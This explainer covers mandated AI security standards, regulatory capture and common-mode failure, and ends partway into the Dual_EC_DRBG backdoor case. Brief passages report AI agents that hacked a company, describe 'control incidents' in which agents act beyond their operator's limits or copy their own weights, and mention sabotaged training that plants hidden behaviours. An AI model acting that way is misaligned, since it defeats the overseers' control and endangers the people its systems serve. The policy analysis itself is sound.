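# Mandated Technical Standards for AI Security: Regulatory Capture and Common-Mode Failure

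## What are mandated AI security standards, and which exist?

A mandated AI security standard is a technical specification that an AI developer must meet because a law, a regulator or a public contract requires it. AI security means protecting AI systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. It also includes containing risky tests so that the model being tested cannot reach computers outside the laboratory. Governments have taken up the idea of mandated standards because a few companies, known as frontier developers, now train models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and a stolen copy of such a model is as capable as the original.

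Any such mandate carries two risks. The companies it binds may steer the standard towards their own interests, which economists and lawyers call capture. And if the standard leads every company to protect itself in the same way, a single flaw may defeat all their defences, which engineers call common-mode failure. As of December 2026, few binding standards exist. The laws in force mainly require developers to publish a security plan they write themselves, while several proposals before Congress would go further.

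### What needs protecting, and from whom

The most valuable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes a vast amount of computing, but they are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on other hardware. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy, monitor its use or refuse dangerous requests made to it. A thief can also retrain the copy to remove its built-in refusals.

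Training runs also need protection, because an intruder who alters the training data or code could plant a hidden behaviour that surfaces only after the developer has unknowingly released the sabotaged model. So do the accounts, code stores and interfaces through which staff work with unreleased models, because someone who takes over one of these can use a model without holding its weights. According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, something similar happened to the developer Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began.

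Possible attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services, and concern in Washington centres on China. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already taking model weights from American companies.

An AI system can also be the threat itself. In the summer of 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks without constant human direction, hacked the technology company Hugging Face. On 16 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responded with ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. National Law Review's *When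 the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices rest on a distinction between ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which someone attacks a system, and "control incidents", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The dangers the agencies list include an agent copying model weights. Measures to contain agents therefore overlap a good deal with measures to prevent theft, since tight access rights and a monitored gateway to the internet will slow down both a spy and a runaway agent.

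### Why a firm may spend too little

Developers have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights, since a theft hands the product to a rival. The case for a mandate rests on the losses that a theft causes everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set of controls costs a company $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the controls save it an average of $10 million a year, which is less than they cost. If the theft would also do $4 billion of damage to hospitals, banks and power companies, the controls save society as a whole $50 million a year, which makes them worth buying, but the company still has no financial reason to buy them.

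Competition has the same effect, because a rival may release its product first while a company spends time hardening its systems. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate committee on homeland security in January 2027, told an interviewer that AI companies are under enormous pressure to release products quickly.

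This argument from incentives does not show how large the shortfall is, or even that every company has one. Brundage et al. (2026) concluded that people outside the leading developers cannot reliably judge whether the companies' safety and security claims are accurate. This may itself reduce spending on security, because a company that invests heavily cannot easily prove it to customers or regulators, and so gets little credit over a competitor that only claims to have done the same.

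### RAND's five security levels

Calling an AI developer "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, supplied a common vocabulary for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranks protection by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker whom the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
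| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for an easy target and spend moderate effort on it |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups, and insiders such as a disloyal employee |
| SL4 | The world's leading cyber powers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same powers when the target is a top priority |

The difficulty rises unevenly from level to level. Good commercial practice meets much of the SL2 standard. SL3 requires a company to guard against its own staff, who are already past most of its defences. At SL4 and SL5 the attacker can draw on a state's resources, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. The cost of the upper levels is still uncertain, so *After Mythos*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends a small government and industry pilot to learn whether advanced protections are feasible for running models and what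 they would cost.

Each level on RAND's scale describes a result that is hard to verify. A company can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, but nobody can commission a realistic simulation of a foreign intelligence service's best attack. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, already cite the levels in their safety policies, but neither California's AI safety law nor the EU's AI Act uses them. The levels would become binding only if a public authority adopted them through one of several legal routes.

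### How a technical document becomes binding

Most security standards begin as advice. The ten practices of October 2026 are a typical case, since no company has to follow them.

A statute is the most direct way to change that. The legislature can write the technical requirement into the law itself, but it usually orders an agency to set the requirement. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how this would work under the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to carry out a rulemaking, with public comment, on minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Those plans would have to cover the cybersecurity of model weights. Large developers would then have to write plans that meet the requirements, follow them, and undergo a yearly independent audit. A violation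 could cost up to $1 million a day.

Incorporation by reference is quicker for the agency because it doesn't have to draft the standard itself. Its rule cites an existing document by title and edition, often one that a private body wrote, and the cited text gains the force of law. Under US federal practice, only the cited edition is binding, so if the private body publishes a better one, the old edition remains law until the agency amends its rule. The FRONTIER Act contains a looser version of this technique. It would require developers' plans to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". Under that clause, a voluntary NIST document could gain legal weight just by becoming widely accepted.

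European Union law gives some technical standards legal weight through a "presumption of conformity". The statute sets a broad requirement, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a detailed technical standard for meeting it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that its own method meets the requirements. Few companies will want to do that, so a formally voluntary standard tends to become the normal way to comply with the law.

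Governments can also impose security standards as customers, by making them a condition of a contract, which requires no new legislation. A presidential order of June 2026 requires directives that are mandatory for civilian agencies. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the agencies will probably pass new technical baselines on to their contractors. A developer can always decline a contract, but this is harder the more of its business is with the state.

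Standards can also gain legal force through the courts. In a negligence suit, the court must decide whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard is convenient evidence of what a careful company does. Neither complying with the standard nor departing from it guarantees the outcome, but lawyers and insurers will advise their clients to follow it closely. The vaguer the legal duty, the more such a standard matters. In September 2026 senators were debating a "duty of care" for AI developers, and Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). If that duty became law, somebody would have to define the term, and existing voluntary guidance would be the obvious source.

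### Capture and common-mode failure

Voluntary guidance can become law in many ways, so it is worth influencing early. Regulatory capture means steering a rule, or its enforcement, towards the interests of a regulated or otherwise interested party and away from the public purpose. Suppose a school asks the owner of the local uniform shop to draft its dress code, and the code requires a crest that only this shop embroiders. The owner need not have lied or bribed anyone, and may sincerely believe that the crest is good for school spirit. In AI security, the interested party might be a developer, a cloud company, a seller of security products or an auditor.

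Common-mode failure happens when several supposedly separate systems fail in the same way because they share a flaw, a component or an assumption. If someone sets two alarm clocks and plugs both into the same socket, the second clock helps if the first one breaks, but a power cut stops both. Similarly, if a mandate led every frontier developer to protect its model weights with the same product in the same configuration, an attacker who found a flaw in that product could try to exploit it against all of them.

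### What is in force in December 2026

Laws on AI security impose two kinds of duty. The more common by far is a duty to publish a security plan. The developer decides how much protection is enough, and the authority can punish it for having no plan or for breaking its own promises. The other is a duty to meet a standard that somebody else sets. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that a duty to keep a safety framework recurs across American and international rules, and that the state proposals that became law were the more modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. Developers had written such frameworks before the laws required them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists the security of model weights as a shared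 component. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* devotes a chapter to managing security risk.

California's SB 53 made this practice law on 1 January 2026. Developers of large frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The framework must describe how the company secures its unreleased weights. A company that departs from its published framework breaks the law, but it chooses the framework's terms itself, and modest commitments are easier to meet than ambitious ones.

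New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, although neither had taken full effect by December 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and its disclosure requirements begin on the same day as New York's law. The Illinois law goes further than California's by requiring yearly independent audits of frontier models, and Mondaq describes it as the first state law to do so.

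The European Union comes closest to requiring AI developers to meet a security standard. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A provider cannot meet this duty just by publishing a weak plan and following it. However, the Act leaves the meaning of "adequate" open. Until a European standard settles it, providers may rely on an EU Code of Practice, which has its own security terms, to show that they comply.

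The United States has no binding federal security standard written for frontier developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. Classified benchmarks determine which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, and does not plan to publish it.

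This process may not be fully voluntary in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that it has depended on government pressure and on companies probably judging that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She points to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models in June. According to Mills, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before foreigners could use two of its models, after someone had found a way round their safeguards. Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June. The government can therefore already stop a model on security grounds, but it has no published rule setting out in advance what security a developer must have.

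The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is lighter still. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk of xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists: internal controls on models in training and in use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant partly to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, so the Accord addresses at least containment. The signatories also agree to "meet regularly to establish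 standards". If they do, the first American standard for frontier AI security may come from a meeting of the six companies it covers. The law firm adds that this could raise antitrust concerns.

### The federal texts now pending

Several texts would replace or supplement these voluntary arrangements. They differ most in who would write the standard.

| Text | Sponsor | Binding or voluntary | Who writes the standard |
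|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft, June 2026) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Binding disclosure and audits; voluntary security standards | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Binding | Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements; developers write their plans |
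| AI Cyber Defense Act (October 2026) | Reps. Harrigan (R) and Whitesides (D) | Voluntary | NIST, together with industry |
| American AI Security Act (reported September 2026, unconfirmed) | Reps. Gottheimer (D) and Lawler (R) | Binding review before release | No standard reported; NSA would evaluate the models |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) | No named author | Would bind, but is only an outline | NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies |

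The first two share their sponsors and much of their structure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. According to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would raise the centre's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million. The FRONTIER Act of July moved the power to set minimum requirements to the new under secretary and made those requirements binding. Its yearly audit applies to companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending above $10 billion over the same period must also retain a licensed outside body for continuous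 assessment. The official summary doesn't specify how strong the protection of weights must be. That would be decided in the 180 days after enactment, away from the public debate over the bill.

The AI Cyber Defense Act is narrower and gives industry a formal role. According to MeriTalk, NIST would work with AI companies to define and counter "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract a model's capabilities without stealing its weights. A roundtable that includes AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would write further voluntary standards for using AI in defence. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would instead direct the NSA to find weaknesses in advanced AI systems and issue guidance against foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*.

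According to Mills, writing for a small trade outlet, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The NSA could then test how useful the models are for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This account lacks official confirmation. The tests would assess what a model can do, but would not by themselves specify how to protect its weights.

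The November framework, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes furthest towards a government-written standard. It is modelled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Within six months, federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check protection against theft and misuse. The document names no author and does not explain how agencies would acquire enough technical knowledge to write such a scale so quickly.

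### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Committee chairs will change as a result, and Senator Maria Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee. She has proposed that NIST write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm and that independent auditors verify compliance (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Hassan wants to bar companies from releasing new models until they prove that safeguards against terrorist use are in place.

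The Democrats' majorities are too small to pass a binding standard on their own. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which leaves the Democrats eleven and about thirty-one votes short. Any binding standard therefore needs the support of either the president or a sizeable number of Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is most likely to happen on security. He counts protecting weights against Chinese theft among the measures that are already popular in both parties, some of which might attract 70 to 90 senators. That is one commentator's guess, but the pending bills lend it some support, since most have sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New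 Congress* (2026) lists eleven co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors must reintroduce them and can change them when they do. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving California, New York and Illinois free to set stricter requirements.

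## How can incumbents shape a security standard?

If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the rulemaking that followed would determine how strongly developers must protect their model weights. Few voters would follow that process, but developers, cloud companies, security vendors and auditors would have strong reasons to. Economic theory dating from 1971 suggests that the likely result is regulatory capture.

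### The theory of capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state can compel people, he reasoned, and an industry with enough political power can use that compulsion to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. He expected firms to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share. Voters rarely stop such arrangements, because each loses only a little and learning about the rule takes time, while a single firm may have millions of dollars at stake.

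One of Stigler's cases involved a technical standard, the limits that American states set on the size and weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Stigler found stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short, since trucks competed best with trains over short distances, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have longer rail journeys, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so legislatures that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are harder to explain by safety. Both states let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but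 only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains, although the same load causes the same road wear in both cases.

Stigler's general claim was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that businesses often oppose costly rules and lose, and that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of his article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's later, milder version, in which a rule may improve health or safety on balance but still favour large firms, because they can bear its fixed costs more easily. Peltzman's examples are the American requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and the 2010 bank rules, which led many smaller banks to close or sell up. A security standard could likewise prevent thefts of model weights and also protect the largest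 developers from competition.

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of research on regulatory capture gives two definitions of the term, both quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026). In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agency that should control them. In the broad sense, special interests affect any kind of state intervention. The broad sense suits AI security better because a cloud provider or an auditor can steer a standard that binds only developers. On its own, though, it would count almost any successful attempt to persuade an official as capture.

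Carpenter and David Moss asked for more evidence in their collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They argued that someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this change and did enough to bring it about. An industry's approval of a rule meets none of these conditions by itself. The first condition is often the hardest to meet in AI security, since people who agree that theft is dangerous may disagree about how much to spend on preventing it.

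### Weak rules and rules that burden rivals

Industry influence can push a standard in opposite directions. A developer that wants less regulation might persuade officials to leave the threat from disloyal employees out of the standard, which would lower the requirement from roughly SL3 to SL2 on RAND's scale. Carpenter calls this "corrosive capture". A developer that has already built a secure data centre might instead persuade officials to require a purpose-built one, in order to hold back competitors. This is closer to the kind of capture Stigler described.

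A company can ask for strict rules where it already complies and loose ones where it doesn't. A former congressional staffer described part of this strategy in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. Large companies may want the law to adopt their existing practices, the staffer said, because this spares them new spending and forces competitors up to the same level.

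A rule that burdens rivals is hard to recognise as capture because it looks strict, and people who care about safety may campaign for it. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison shows how sincere campaigners can help a company that stands to gain, but it doesn't show whether the rule they prefer is a good one. For a standard against theft, that depends on the thefts it would prevent and what it would cost.

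### Defining the threat and deciding who must comply

An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that influence matters most before a rule is drafted, because the early framing determines what the draft looks like. Framing a security standard mainly means choosing which attackers it should stop. If officials want to stop foreign spies, they will concentrate on intruders and stolen passwords. If they also worry about AI agents that copy their own weights, they must examine how the developer runs its tests, which the developer may consider a private matter. A company that holds a workshop for officials on "the main risks" can influence the choice of attackers without mentioning any specific rule.

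The next decision is which companies the standard covers. This matters because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a standard cost every developer $30 million a year for guards, monitoring staff, secure hardware and audits, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.15% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 30%. That could be enough to make the smaller company sell itself to a larger one.

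These percentages overstate the burden on a start-up that relies on investors' money. If the smaller company spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the standard would cost it about 9% of its average annual development budget. An economist at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that concern about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This claim goes too far because 9% is a serious cost, but the price of computing probably keeps out more competitors than a security rule would.

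Legislators can protect small companies with a threshold. If the illustrative standard applied only above $500 million in revenue, the company earning $100 million would pay nothing. But a company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would have to spend $30 million, or 6% of its revenue, so companies just above the threshold would lobby to raise it. The largest developers might prefer a lower threshold that covers more of their competitors. Companies would also have reason to dispute definitions, including whether "revenue" means that of the AI business or its parent company.

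A threshold based on computing power raises similar questions. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has the duties tied to the threshold in the EU but not in California. Wei and colleagues report industry attempts to raise the EU's threshold and to widen an exemption for open-source models. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, and each revision gives companies another chance to lobby.

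Large companies do not always win these contests. Stigler observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Exemptions for small AI developers would fit this pattern. They would also weaken security, because an exempt company's model may be just as dangerous as a large company's and easier to steal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that spent billions of dollars but had little revenue because it had no product on sale would escape the yearly audit.

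A standard can also exempt existing facilities. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a "grandfather clause", which frees established firms from a new requirement, always raises the relative cost of entering the industry. If a standard imposed strict building rules only on new data centres, established developers could keep using their old centres while newcomers paid to meet the rules.

### Supplying the expertise and filling the committee

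Once officials have settled the scope, they need to know what protection is practical. According to Dickinson, agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even a specialist in government may not know how companies use the technology from day to day. In security, that would include how many employees need access to the weights on a typical day, or how much it slows work if a second person has to approve each copy.

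The main objection to treating developers' involvement as suspect is that they have this knowledge. Without it, an agency might require companies to keep all weights on machines with no outside connection, which would prevent many thefts but also stop companies from running the models for their customers. Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable for this reason. A company may also support a rule because the rule is good. One policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some companies could genuinely agree that public health and safety should be a priority. Stigler's theory largely excludes this possibility because, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out, he assumed but did not demonstrate that private and public interests conflict.

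Still, a company that supplies the facts can choose which ones to supply. The former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military produces the figures and understands them better, so the outsider loses the argument even when the policy is wrong.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 American consultations and proposed rules about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. This offers little support for the idea that companies can capture a rule through comments alone by overwhelming officials with technical material. However, a count of citations would miss unpublished engineering data from inside a company and anything said at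 a private meeting.

An agency may discuss a company's comment at length and still leave the rule unchanged. Tran and colleagues cite research by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text stayed the same in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often discuss comments they intend to reject, which makes their decisions easier to defend in court.

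Private standards committees can give companies more direct control, because the members write the text themselves. Attending a committee that met for two days a month over three years would take a security engineer 72 working days, not counting travel or preparation. A large developer can pay several engineers to attend, while a university researcher has to find the time between other duties. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that industry would be over-represented on such bodies for this reason. One European interviewee also suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of AI standards committees, which would help a company that wanted no standard yet.

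### Writing the control and designing the test

A committee can describe a control in a way that favours one of its members. Dickinson argues that dominant technology companies promote their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different systems or less money will struggle to copy them. For example, a rule against theft by employees could require that no single employee can copy the weights, or it could require a specific type of encrypted processor that only one company sells. The chip may work very well, but only the second wording guarantees that company a market. If every developer then had to buy the chip, capture would have created a risk of common-mode failure.

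A weak compliance test can undo a strong requirement. A standard might demand protection against organised criminals but test for it only with two weeks of attempted break-ins through the public website. A company could then pass without anyone checking its contractors' accounts or the research computers where staff keep unfinished models. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies already promote misleading measures of AI ethics, by treating the demographic diversity of generated images as though it were most of the field. In security, a company could similarly cite the number of employees who completed a training course as evidence that its model weights are safe.

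### Funding the standard and interpreting it later

Whoever funds a standards body or an auditor gains influence over it. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to avoid a damaging finding, even if nobody asks it to. Governments may also rely on industry money. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government roles have no public funding and need an outside sponsor. Independent funding and rules about board membership could reduce this dependence, though each has drawbacks.

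A company that fails to change the text of a standard can still influence how it is interpreted. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and the FRONTIER Act refers to "widely-accepted" approaches. Officials will have to explain those words in guidance, answer companies' questions and decide which violations to penalize. Those who expect to work for a developer later may be reluctant to interpret the words strictly. Enforcement can also be weak without any lobbying, because officials lack staff or expertise, but this is capture only if the industry helped cause the shortage. A grantmaker in the interview study recalled that Facebook's platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and blamed years of weak enforcement on officials who neither understood the technology nor had the capacity to police it.

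### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees were American, but three interviews were from the EU and one was from the United Kingdom. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each interview, they presented a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then independently classified the anonymous transcripts.

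| Mechanism | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer attention towards certain problems, solutions or measurements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners, panels and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research, or control the computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones |
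| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles and events, or build close ties with journalists |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give money to candidates, or offer favours such as speaking invitations |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delay or disrupt a formal process |
| Information overload | 1 | Submit more material than officials can assess |

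Most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation against competitors, and in two of those the expert doubted that it was happening. A think-tank executive argued that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so had little to protect. That argument is less convincing now that the FRONTIER Act has a special tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue.

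The table shows how many interviews raised each mechanism, not how much the mechanism affected policy. One meeting that changed a threshold could matter more than many sponsored panels. Interviewees were shown a list, which may have prompted some of their answers, and the sample was neither random nor large. The interviews concerned American AI policy in general, at a time when none of the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave once a security standard binds them. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, and the paper warns readers against concluding from its findings that it had.

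AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* summarises a study that found a larger number of cases, 249, each fitting one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. The cases came from 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. This method can show which kinds of influence attract attention, but a case in a news article does not establish that a rule changed or that the change harmed the public.

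### Is AI especially exposed to capture?

Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, his reasons are that the technology is complex, the stakes are high, and power lies with a few large firms. He worries that those firms will use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly and shut out smaller developers. In the surveys he cites, between 62% and 79% of people support regulating AI, but he thinks the design of the regulatory process matters as much as its goals. He finds the existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

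His reasons make capture plausible but don't show how often it will occur or which way it will push the rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly expected companies to seek weaker rules, which would leave weights under-protected and do little to keep competitors out. If they are right, a campaign against "capture" could serve the industry. Wei and colleagues note that companies sometimes allege capture when it suits them, and cite Adler (2021) on Boston, where complaints of capture helped to legitimise the deregulation of taxis and similar services.

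Dickinson draws a more radical conclusion than Metcalf. He would mostly avoid new laws for specific technologies and leave courts to apply general principles such as negligence, partly because large companies can shape any new statute. That approach would give lobbyists fewer new laws to influence, but it is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Courts usually act after the harm, and a ruling cannot recall a stolen copy. The victims of a later cyberattack might never learn which model the attackers used. Since judges would probably consult published standards, the companies that shaped those standards would also keep much of their influence.

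### How to tell expertise from capture

Officials need the companies' knowledge, so they and outside observers need ways to check whether the companies are also steering the standard in their own favor. Some signs of this are visible in drafts, comments and meeting records.

| What to check | Points towards expertise | Points towards capture |
|---|---|---|
| Technical claims | The company provides data or a method that outsiders can test | The company asks officials to trust it |
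| Purpose of a control | The drafters can name the attack it stops | Nobody can name an attack that a cheaper control would miss |
| Alternatives | Competitors may use any method that stops the same attack | Only the proposer's product or system qualifies |
| Cost to the proposer | The company would have to change its own practice | The company already complies, and only its competitors would pay |
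| Exemptions | They follow the danger of the model | They match the circumstances of one company |
| Changes between drafts | New evidence came before the change | A private meeting came before it, and the agency gives no technical reason |

No single sign of capture is enough to reject a proposal. Suppose a developer proposes that two people must approve every copy of the weights, and it already follows this practice. Only its competitors would bear the cost of changing, which counts against the proposal. But the rule would help prevent an obvious attack, theft by one disloyal employee, and any company could comply using software of its own choosing. Officials should probably accept it. If the developer added that the approvals must run on its own cloud service, officials should ask what further attack that would stop.

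Weakening is harder to spot, because the evidence is a requirement that has disappeared. Comparing successive drafts against RAND's levels would help. If an early draft covered disloyal employees and the final one did not, the agency should be able to explain what it learned in between, for example that a trial showed the controls to be unworkable. All of these checks require access to the text, so they can't be applied to the White House's unpublished framework for testing new models.

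## What happened when interested parties shaped earlier standards?

Cryptography is one of the few fields in which outsiders can trace influence over a security standard from the first proposal to the damage, because cryptographers can usually read the standards they argue about and their disputes leave emails, drafts and meeting records. The best-recorded case is a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 and whose output the NSA could probably predict.

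### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a back door

Encryption depends on secret numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A computer collects a little true randomness from its hardware and stretches it into a long series of numbers, using an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a hidden number, its internal state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers, including the encryption keys.

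Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) relies on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the multiplier. At each step, the generator multiplies its state by Q to get the next output and by P to get its next state.

The weakness is easier to see with ordinary numbers. Suppose the constants Q and P are 7 and 21, so that P is three times Q. If the state is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who sees only the output but knows the secret multiplier, 3, can calculate the next state as 3 × 35 = 105. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the multiplier by division. On an elliptic curve, only the person who chose the constants is likely to know it, because that person can pick the multiplier first and use it to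 derive one constant from the other. The real algorithm omits 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe in *Dual EC* how this works against TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A server sends some random numbers openly at the start of a connection and uses others to make secret keys, so an eavesdropper who knows the multiplier can use the open numbers to predict the secret ones. The real multiplier is not public, so the researchers and several colleagues put their own constants into four software libraries and attacked the modified versions. On a cluster of 16 processors, breaking a connection took a few seconds with one version of BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security, and about an hour with another.

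### How it became a standard

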